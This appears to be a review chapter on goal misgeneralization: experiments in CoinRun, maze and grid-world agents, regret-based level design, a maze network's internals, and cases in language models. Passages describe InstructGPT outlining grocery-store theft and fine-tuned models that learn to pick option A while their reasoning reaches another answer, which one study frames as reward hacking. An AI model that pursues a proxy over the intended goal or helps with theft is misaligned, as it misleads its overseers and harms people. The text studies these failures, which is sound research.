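Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly during training. They counted two kinds of failure. The first was a capability failure, where the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training. The second was missing the coin and carrying on to the end, which they measured on levels with randomly placed coins.

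Agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels missed far fewer coins than agents trained with none placed randomly. If Langosco and colleagues set the share by level, 2,000 of their 100,000 training levels had randomly placed coins. Larger shares helped further, so 2% didn't remove the failure completely. A smaller share might be enough for most of the improvement, but 2% was the smallest positive share they tried.

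The random coins barely reduce a misgeneralizing agent's return. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained with the coin always at the end still took 59% of randomly placed coins, mostly by running into them. Such an agent would miss at most 41% of the coins in the 2% of levels that place them randomly, which lowers its average undiscounted return by about 0.8%. Training nevertheless corrected most of the misgeneralization.

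Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They trained agents with coins anywhere between some starting point and the end, setting the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level went for coins anywhere in the level. This result is an average over ten seeds, each tested for 1,000 episodes.

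With a starting point of 80%, the coin is 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, so it is short of the end in about two thirds of levels. These counterexamples were common but close to the usual case, whereas Langosco and colleagues used rare ones in which the coin could be anywhere. Both kinds were enough to reduce misgeneralization. Neither team tested counterexamples that were both rare and close to the usual case, so it's unclear how an agent trained on those would do.

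### A corner region instead of a corner

The results in mazes were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Even with a region of only five squares by five, the cheese is seldom on the corner square, so most training mazes are counterexamples to the proxy "go to the corner square" and α is close to 1. No training maze is a counterexample to a second proxy, "go to the corner region, then look for the cheese", because the cheese is always in the region. α is zero for this proxy whatever the size of the region, but a larger region leaves fewer places in the maze where the proxy would fail.

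Some of the improvement with larger regions may also come from the test, because as the region grows, more test mazes have the cheese somewhere it could have been in training. The mazes vary in size up to 25×25. A region of size 5 covers 4% of the largest maze and all of any maze that is 5×5 or smaller, while a region of size 16 covers about 41% of the largest maze and all of the many mazes that are 16×16 or smaller. Testing only on cheese outside the region would separate this effect from a real change in what the agent learned.

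### Inside a network trained near the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied Langosco and colleagues' agent with the 5×5 region, a network with 3.5 million parameters, to find out when it goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner.

The experiment used about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reaches a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse has to leave the route to the corner to reach the cheese, so it can't take the cheese in passing. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, went to the corner in many of the others, and reached neither in some.

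Three distances helped predict the outcome: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A statistical model based on these distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the maze influences which one it pursues.

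Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. The mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps affects the return. A network that had learned only to maximize its discounted return would ignore straight-line distance. The researchers suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of going to it.

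These distances tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. Peli and Alex, two members of the team, reanalysed four maze properties that had seemed to predict the mouse's choice. They found strong evidence that two of the properties influence the choice and weak evidence for a third, and they concluded that the fourth was a statistical artefact. In an online discussion, another member, monte m, reported that the mouse always found the cheese when the cheese was in the 5×5 region used in training. Success changed with distance from the corner, though not linearly, and monte m cautioned that this pattern isn't direct evidence of a cause.

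Mini and colleagues also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, and found by eye that 11 of them track the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also send the mouse to some parts of a maze by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a large positive value.

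These edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner. Similarly, with values copied from other mazes, the mouse went to the false cheese position if it was near the corner and ignored it if it was far away. So the network can represent cheese in a distant place without the mouse going there.

This was not a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition, because the network had learned to recognize cheese and could find its way through the mazes. In some mazes, it still didn't go to the cheese. Mini and colleagues report mostly consistent behaviour in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions, so the mixture of goals isn't specific to one training run.

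### Three grid worlds with a controlled share

In the maze experiments, changing the region changed both the number of counterexamples and what they looked like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated the two by writing one generator for ordinary levels and one for distinguishing levels. Each training level came from the distinguishing generator with probability α and from the ordinary one otherwise. They trained agents with α from 0.00001 to 0.1, using α = 0 and α = 1 as baselines, and tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

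They built three environments, all on a 13×13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary levels have the cheese in the top left corner, and distinguishing levels have it anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish. The cheese is on the dish in ordinary levels, and the two have independent random positions in distinguishing levels. Reaching either one ends the run.
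- In their version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have scarce keys and distinguishing levels have scarce chests.

The agent receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones rather than an image, with one grid for the walls, one for the mouse, one for the cheese and so on. Cheese on a Dish has six identical grids for the dish and one for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to make the dish more prominent and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

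In about 7% of the levels from the distinguishing generator in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is walled off from the mouse, so these levels provide no evidence against the proxy. The true α is therefore slightly lower than the stated one, and even a perfect agent can't earn full reward on the test.

With domain randomization, which is ordinary training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests learned the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they were still capable but pursued the proxy.

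An agent can still learn a proxy when training contains many counterexamples. Each run in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, in batches of 32,768 steps from 256 copies of the environment. If every copy received a new level for each batch, the agent trained on about 1.6 million levels. At α = 0.01, about 16,000 of them would have been distinguishing levels. That is eight times the 2,000 that helped so much in CoinRun, yet the mouse still learned to go to the corner.

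The change from one goal to the other can be partial. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each setting on 122 copies of the same maze, each with the cheese in a different place. As α grew, the agents generally found the cheese in more of these places, but some that did well overall still failed to collect it in certain places. An average return on random mazes can hide a small set of positions where the agent still pursues the proxy goal.

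### Training against the worst levels

Domain randomization uses counterexamples only as often as they come up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with regret-based environment design, in which an automatic adversary chooses the training levels. The regret of a policy π in level θ is the best possible return there minus the return that the policy earns:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

A mouse that goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a regret close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere within reach. An adversary that selects mazes for high regret will therefore choose ones with the cheese elsewhere, even if nobody has specified that the corner is a proxy.

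One method they tested, robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of new levels from the ordinary training distribution.
2. The current agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each.
3. The levels with the highest regret go into a store of 4,096 levels and push out those with lower regret.
4. In about a third of the rounds, the agent instead plays levels from the store and learns from them, and the program updates their regret estimates.

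If α is 0.01, a batch of 256 mazes contains two or three with the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner fails in nearly all of these, so those mazes enter the store and stay there, while most ordinary mazes drop out. Counterexamples soon make up much more than 1% of the mouse's training. Once the mouse learns to reach the cheese in them, its regret on them falls and the adversary selects other levels more often.

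The other method, ACCEL, adds a step after the agent has trained on a set of stored levels. The program makes 12 small random changes to each level, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and considers adding the changed levels to the store. One useful counterexample can therefore produce many similar ones.

The objective behind these methods, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all the level distributions the adversary could choose. In Theorem 2, Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that any policy within ε of this optimum earns an average true return in deployment within ε of the best possible.

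The proof is short. Let Λ stand for a distribution of levels. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret:

G(π, Λ_deploy) ≤ max G(π, Λ) ≤ min max G(π′, Λ) + ε = 0 + ε

The middle step is the assumption that training came within ε of the optimum. The optimum is zero regret because the agent observes the level, so some policy acts perfectly in every level.

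The adversary can also put all its weight on a single level, so regret can't exceed ε in any level. If ε is 0.01, the corner mouse that loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level doesn't qualify, however rare those levels are. Theorem 1 does allow this mouse under ordinary training with α = 0.01.

α doesn't appear in the guarantee, which holds even if ordinary training would never produce a distinguishing level. But the theorem assumes an adversary that can choose any level in the environment. If the adversary only finds levels within η of the worst, the bound becomes ε + η. The guarantee can also weaken when the agent can't see everything relevant about a level. Two levels might look the same and require different actions, in which case no policy can avoid regret in both, and the adversary may concentrate on such levels instead of those that expose the proxy.

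Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. So no objective weaker than minimax regret can guarantee good behaviour under every shift. An agent could still generalize well to a particular shift after ordinary training, as agents in CoinRun did.

### Why the adversary needs regret

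Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that picks the levels where the agent earns the lowest return, but the resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. In Cheese in the Corner, this adversary filled about 80% of its store with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% in the ordinary distribution. No policy can earn anything in these mazes, so the agent couldn't learn from them. Since the best possible return is zero, regret is zero too, and an adversary that selects levels for high regret soon removes them.

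Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The exact method uses a computer search to find the best return in each level, either by finding the shortest path in the mazes or by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects in Keys and Chests. The sampled method subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has earned there.

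The sampled estimate can miss the levels that matter most. Suppose an agent in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests always spends so long on the keys that it opens only one chest. Its best return and its average are both about 1, so its estimated regret is zero, though it could have earned nearly 3. In a second level, which has plenty of chests, the agent has opened three once and averages two, so its estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore selects the second level, and the agent keeps collecting keys.

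In a maze with one piece of cheese, a single lucky run is enough to correct the estimate. If a mouse that heads for the corner finds the cheese once by chance, its best return is near 1 while its average is near 0, and the estimate then reflects how badly it does on that level. An agent is much less likely to open three scarce chests quickly by chance.

### How little evidence was enough

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while domain randomization failed. Some regret-based methods still worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did best, and was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 0.00001 (0.001%). If it drew 256 new levels per batch, it drew only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of Cheese in the Corner. The rest of its training on distinguishing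 levels came from replaying and editing stored levels.

The results were less reliable with sampled regret. PLR⊥ with this estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than ordinary training. Its adversary didn't raise the share of distinguishing levels there, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the adversary's greater freedom made it more susceptible to errors from the biased estimates. The best result depends on an exact calculation that is feasible in a small grid world. They present this calculation as a stand-in for better estimators than currently exist.

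| Experiment | Training method | Counterexamples | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Ordinary | Coin anywhere in a share of levels | 2% helped greatly; nothing smaller tried |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Ordinary | Coin near the end | Last 20% of the level was enough |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Ordinary | Cheese in a corner region | Location proxy lasted until the region was quite large |
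| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Ordinary | Cheese anywhere in a share of levels | About 10% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Regret-based, all versions | Same | 1%; less for some versions |
| Cheese on a Dish | Ordinary | Cheese apart from the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Ordinary | Scarce chests | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | ACCEL, sampled regret | Same | Worse than ordinary training |
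| All three grid worlds | ACCEL, exact regret | As above | 0.001%, the smallest positive share tried |

Each method learned from the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods took longer to run because they also have to play levels just to estimate regret. Their runs took about 80 minutes in the two cheese environments, compared with 40 for domain randomization. The extra time doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization from the usual 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At the lowest positive shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

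### Edits at α = 0

PLR⊥ fails when training has no distinguishing levels, because it has none to store. The standard version of ACCEL also fails, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted its edits to those that don't change a level's type, so it can move walls and the mouse but not the cheese.

Further experiments used edits that could change a level's type. One version ended each series of edits by placing the cheese at random, whatever the value of α. It filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, under both methods of estimating regret, and this could prevent goal misgeneralization. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit randomly set whether keys or chests were scarce.

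Strictly speaking, these agents did train on counterexamples, which came from the edits instead of the original distribution. Someone also had to decide to make the cheese's position editable, and a designer who thinks of that could randomize the position from the start. The adversary's advantage is that the designer needn't know which of many possible changes will expose a proxy, since the program can try all the changes it is able to make and keep those that cause regret.

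Other versions show how much copying counterexamples matters. In one, the last edit reset the level to a distinguishing type with probability α and to an ordinary type otherwise. This could create new counterexamples, but it usually turned existing ones back into ordinary levels. This version did worse than the standard one, which can't turn an ordinary level into a counterexample but can make many variants of a counterexample it has found. A version that applied the resetting edits only some of the time performed between the two.

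### Why the thresholds differ

Ordinary training with 2% counterexamples greatly improved the CoinRun agent, but training with 1% didn't correct the mouse in Cheese in the Corner. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the mouse's threshold is somewhere between 1% and about 10%, and Langosco and colleagues reported a large improvement at 2%, not a complete correction. Still, the CoinRun result suggests that the agent there needed a smaller share of counterexamples than the mouse did.

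The amount of reward a mistake loses probably isn't one of them. A corner mouse loses nearly the full reward in each solvable counterexample, unless it crosses the cheese on its way. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, it loses up to about 0.9% of its return. The CoinRun agent at 2% lost at most about 0.8%, by the estimate above, and training corrected it anyway. The size of the loss may matter more in Keys and Chests, because an agent that collects too many keys often still opens the chests later. Nobody has tested this by changing the size of the loss while keeping the share of counterexamples the same.

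Training length matters in Cheese on a Dish, the only environment where it has been tested. At α = 0.001, the agent trained with domain randomization learned the proxy in 200 million steps, then gradually abandoned it with more training. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should leave a smaller margin for a policy that is slightly worse than the best. At lower values of α, more training brought diminishing returns. CoinRun and Cheese in the Corner both used 200 million steps, so length alone can't explain the difference between them, but other settings could. Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, and a stronger bonus for varied actions, which might have helped their agent come across misplaced coins. These explanations are conjectures, since neither team varied those settings.

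The input format also affects how likely an agent is to learn the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of identical grids that showed the dish, while keeping the reward and the levels the same. With a single grid, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even at small α. With more grids, domain randomization became much more likely to learn the proxy, while the regret-based methods changed little. A threshold for α, such as 1% or 10%, therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input and not just on the task.

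This makes the low threshold in Cheese on a Dish more surprising, because its main experiments used six grids to favour the dish. One possible explanation is that the cheese moves in every level, so the network needs information about objects. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese's grid is the same in nearly every training level, so a network can ignore it almost without loss. A mouse that has learned to ignore the cheese may need many counterexamples before it starts to use that grid. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but adding an unrewarded moving object to the corner mazes could.

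How far agents generalize from counterexamples close to the usual case seems to depend on the game. CoinRun agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, while mice trained with cheese near the corner learned to find it reliably only near the corner. A CoinRun agent sees only part of the level, so a coin near the end may look much like a coin halfway along. The mouse sees the whole maze, so its network can treat cheese far from the corner as a different situation. This explanation is also a conjecture, though it fits Mini and colleagues' finding that visual distance influenced the mouse.

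Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly by restricting the cheese in distinguishing levels to a square around the corner and varying the square's size. Domain randomization did badly even when the square covered the whole maze, so the share of distinguishing levels must have been too low for it at any distance, and its results can't be used to judge whether distance matters. The regret-based methods selected the restricted counterexamples, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Nearby counterexamples can therefore be enough in a maze too, at least when the agent trains on them often.

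## Language models and agents built for other purposes

A few cases of goal misgeneralization come from systems that people built for reasons other than studying it. These cases show that the failure can arise without anyone planning it, but it is often hard to find out what the system encountered in training. Researchers who build a maze to study the failure know what training contains because they chose it.

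### The expert and the anti-expert

The best documented of these cases is a DeepMind agent that learns by watching others. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) placed it in a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. The spheres have a correct order, which changes between episodes and which the agent doesn't know. It earns 1 for entering the next sphere in the order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. Five spheres have 24 cyclic orders, and only one of these and its reverse earn full reward, so a random guess is right one time in 12. The agent can avoid guessing by following an expert, a scripted bot that knows the order.

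Shah and colleagues later paired the trained agent with an anti-expert, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the bot and scored far worse, on average over 100 runs, than a policy that moves at random. It still crossed the terrain competently. It received its latest reward as an input, so it could observe every point it lost.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already noticed the problem, which they call objective misgeneralisation. They don't find it surprising, because all the experts in training were close to perfect. But the expert was out of sight roughly half the time. At each step it switched between visible and hidden with a probability that ranged from 2/1800 to 40/1800 during training. An episode lasts 1,800 steps, so the expert appeared or disappeared between 2 and 40 times per episode on average.

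These absences were counterexamples to the proxy "always stay with the partner", as the team's own measure of imitation makes clear:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout (A_full), absent throughout (A_solo) or present only for the first half (A_half). An agent that can only follow has an A_full of about E, an A_solo of about 0 and an A_half of about E/2, so the measure is about 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order scores about E even when the expert leaves halfway, which raises the measure to about 1. In a simple version of the task, the measure first rose to 0.75 and then approached 1, so the agent learned to follow before it learned to remember. An agent trained without the expert's absences couldn't continue alone.

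The expert's absences were not evidence that its demonstrations could be wrong, though. The expert was a nearly perfect bot, so the order it showed was correct apart from any mistakes it made. Training therefore contained no counterexamples, or almost none, to the proxy "visit the order the partner showed".

Two further tests by Bhoopchand and colleagues, each shown for a single episode, help clarify which proxy the agent learned. When the bot showed a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that order on its own. When the bot showed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, the agent switched too, even though it had been earning reward with the right order. The agent therefore seems to use the latest order it has seen rather than the first. Training couldn't distinguish these two proxies because the right order never changed during an episode and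 the experts kept to it.

The agent ignored its own losses. In training, a penalty received while the expert was present nearly always meant that the agent itself had made a mistake, so treating penalties as evidence about the expert would not have helped it. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a neuron in the agent's network that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere. A penalty weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when the bot was present. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a few plotted episodes.

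Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended goal, which is less clear here. In small, flat worlds, agents eventually stopped relying on the expert and worked out the order by trial and error, as an agent beside an anti-expert would need to do. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted to study imitation, so they prevented this by making the worlds harder as the agent improved. The final agent couldn't solve the task when the expert was absent for a whole episode. Still, beside an anti-expert it could have done better without finding the right order, since standing still would have avoided nearly all the losses.

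*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, presents the agent as a method for imitating people in unfamiliar settings. Nobody intended the agent to follow bad advice, and someone had to think of testing it with a misleading partner to find that it does. Unplanned failures of this kind can go unnoticed until someone tries the right test.

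### InstructGPT and the grocery store

InstructGPT's behaviour is easier to describe than its training data. InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested choosing a quiet part of the shop, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, had replied to the same prompt with a list of similar questions.

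Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example. They guess that fine-tuning contained few harmful questions. On innocent questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same response, so the model could have learned either.

Shah and colleagues also give a rival explanation, in which the reward itself was wrong and the model did what it was rewarded for. OpenAI told the labellers who judged the model's answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the advice on stealing. One of InstructGPT's authors told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not.

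The classification depends on how many harmful questions there were and on how labellers would have compared the advice with a polite refusal:

| Harmful questions in fine-tuning | What labellers preferred | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | No comparison to make | Goal misgeneralization without counterexamples |
| A few | Mostly the refusal | Goal misgeneralization with rare counterexamples |
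| A few | Evenly split | Feedback favours neither goal |
| A few or many | Mostly the advice | Misspecified reward |

Noise weakens counterexamples as well as making them harder to count. If every labeller prefers the refusal, it wins by 100 percentage points. If 60% prefer it, it wins by only 20, so each harmful question provides much less evidence against the proxy. If 40% prefer it, each harmful question is evidence for the proxy.

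To tell which row applies, one would need to see the fine-tuning questions and the labellers' judgements as well as the model's answer. The difference matters because adding more harmful questions with the same labellers would help in the second row but make the problem worse in the last.

### What public records contain

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, announced a public spreadsheet of goal misgeneralization cases and invited other researchers to add to it. Classifying a case by its counterexamples requires knowing what the training contained, not just how the agent failed. The anti-expert case can be classified only because Bhoopchand and colleagues published what kinds of expert the agent trained with and how often they disappeared. The forum post *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* raises a related problem,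 that almost all the examples in such collections come from demonstrations and toy environments rather than deployed systems.

Counterexamples are easier to look for in the training data of image classifiers, because it is a fixed list of labelled pictures. Shah and colleagues reinterpret several known failures as goal misgeneralization. One classifier tended to label a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The counterexamples to "detect rulers" are harmless lesions photographed with a ruler and malignant ones photographed without, and anyone with the training photographs could count them. Another classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately chosen wolf pictures that all had snow, so the classifier never saw a wolf without it during training.

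### Ten examples and an instruction

All the relevant data is visible in Evaluating Expressions, a case that Shah and colleagues made with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted Gopher with ten short dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression such as q + f, and a computer asks for the two unknown values one at a time and then gives the answer. These dialogues take the place of training, and a new expression is the test. Unlike in reinforcement learning, there is no reward, and Gopher's weights don't change.

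Shah and colleagues tested new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher generally handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it output a needless question before answering. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer, 8.

All ten dialogues contain exactly two unknowns, so none is a counterexample to either "ask at least one question before answering" or "ask exactly two questions". Gopher followed the first proxy, so something it had learned earlier must have favoured that one.

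The prompt also opens with a written instruction describing a computer system that handles "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the value of an expression once it knows all of them. A person who read this would not ask what 6 is. But the instruction isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't include an expression without unknowns or the correct response to one.

The instruction makes this case different from CoinRun, where nothing in training favoured the coin over the right-hand wall. Gopher had information that settled which goal was intended, but it came as an instruction rather than an example. An experiment could compare the two kinds of evidence by adding a dialogue with no unknowns to some prompts and a more explicit instruction to others. If only the dialogue stopped the needless questions, that would suggest examples influence Gopher's behaviour more than descriptions do.

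The classification also depends on what counts as training. Before it was prompted, Gopher had learned from a vast amount of text, which presumably included many sums followed directly by their answers. Those are counterexamples of a sort, but they aren't in the dialogue format the prompt uses.

### Maths questions whose answer is always A

Some recent work uses reinforcement learning on language models and documents the training data, but the researchers caused the failure deliberately. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes its experiment as a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization. The researchers turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward was accurate for every question, and there were no counterexamples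 to "choose A". Other copies of the models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. All the models then answered 135 new questions with shuffled options.

After training on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always A, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A on about 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right. The copy trained on shuffled options chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Several other models changed in the same way, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

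Although α is zero here, training favored choosing A over solving the problems. Even with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to solve only about two thirds of the problems. When the answer was always A, choosing A earned the full reward for correctness, while a model with that level of skill would have earned about two thirds of it by trying to solve the problems. The formal test doesn't capture this advantage because it compares only the best possible policies, and a perfect solver would also earn the full reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, reaching the coin and running to the end took the same skills.

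This could explain why some stronger models resisted the shortcut, since it offers little improvement when a model already solves nearly every problem. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31% accuracy. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are vulnerable.

The written reasoning suggests that some models could still do the maths. An automatic check found that 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses reached the correct number and then selected a wrong option, usually A. When a second language model judged the responses, the figure was 66%. The two figures are too far apart to give a reliable rate, but both were far higher than after shuffled training. This is the kind of evidence Shah and colleagues' definition requires, since the model can work out the right answer but doesn't choose accordingly.

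The order of training may have contributed. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, a letter followed by reasoning in the second, and reasoning followed by a letter in the third. A model could therefore have learned to choose A before its choice could depend on written reasoning. Mishra and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Training then continued for another 200 steps on shuffled questions, which supplied the missing counterexamples. Some models recovered on maths. But on 50 questions about other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that counterexamples in one subject may not correct the proxy in another.

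### How training can strengthen an existing preference

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose competing policies are visible. They first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Apart from the labels, the questions are identical. At first the model used each name about half the time.

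Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then rewarded correct answers, whichever name the model used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. This stage included no B questions, so training never penalized the rule "answer only questions labelled A". Barzdukas and colleagues call the result a generalization failure rather than a loss of capability, since the model had answered the same questions before.

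Their mathematical model also suggests how training might choose between two goals that earn the same reward. Suppose a system follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and training changes only these probabilities. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i and R the average over the whole mixture. If the probabilities come from a softmax (a standard way to turn scores into probabilities), the score of policy i grows at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). For two policies i and j that both earn the highest reward r\*, it follows that

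d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − R)

If policy i starts out more likely than policy j, the right side is positive as long as the mixture still contains a policy that earns less. Training therefore widens the lead of whichever policy was ahead, even though the reward doesn't distinguish them. A small initial preference for the corner over the cheese could grow this way while the mouse is still learning to get through mazes. The result assumes the policies never change, which isn't true of a network learning from scratch.

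Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose tasks were dated from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its answers for that year but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the problem for that year but did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Each round supplied counterexamples only for the year it covered, so the model could keep failing on tasks from years not yet included in training.

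## Remedies for training without counterexamples

Regret-based environment design can turn a few counterexamples into many, but with none to start from (α = 0), the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested helped only when their edits could create new types of level. This suggests that a remedy for training without counterexamples has to get information from somewhere other than the rewarded training levels. Several teams have tried getting it from a language model's judgement, levels without rewards, an expert at test time or a written instruction.

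### A new reward for the same levels

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, changed the reward but not the training levels. They used Langosco and colleagues' maze, with the cheese in a square region at the upper right corner. After 50 million of 75 million steps, they paused training, gave recordings of the mouse's runs to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, and asked how the mouse might fail in other settings. 80% of the answers included the point that training didn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

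They then recorded 158 runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. From these choices they fitted a reward model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two runs, it predicts that GPT-4 prefers the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The mouse finished its training with this learned reward, but in the original mazes.

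Many of the 158 runs must have been counterexamples, since the cheese was usually away from the corner, but the mouse never trained on them. Its test return improved for regions of size 2 to 7 and 9, most of all at size 4. It didn't improve at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. Even a reward model that always ranked a run to the cheese above a run to an empty corner couldn't have helped there, because no training maze had an empty corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude that the agent will confuse the two goals in this case unless the training data or the network changes.

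The gains at larger sizes are harder to explain, because the original reward also gives nothing to a mouse that misses the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute them to a penalty in the learned reward for heading to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. They describe training one mouse with each reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance. GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge, correctly assessing whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 examples, where guessing would have been right in about 50.

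Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that continuing to train in the varied mazes would have been simpler, but they assume that the designer can't change the training levels or can't compute the true reward in new ones.

### Levels without rewards

In Armstrong and colleagues' *CoinRun* experiment, the agent could enter levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward there. After ordinary training, it explored 50 of these levels, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) then compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right end of the level.

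A person could look at a high-scoring image for each of the two candidate reward functions and choose the function whose image showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the test levels, with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two functions, without a person choosing between them.

| Player | Information beyond ordinary training | Levels in which it took the coin |
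|---|---|---|
| Scripted player that moves right | No training | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | Levels without rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent with the chosen reward | Levels without rewards and one human choice | 71.70% |

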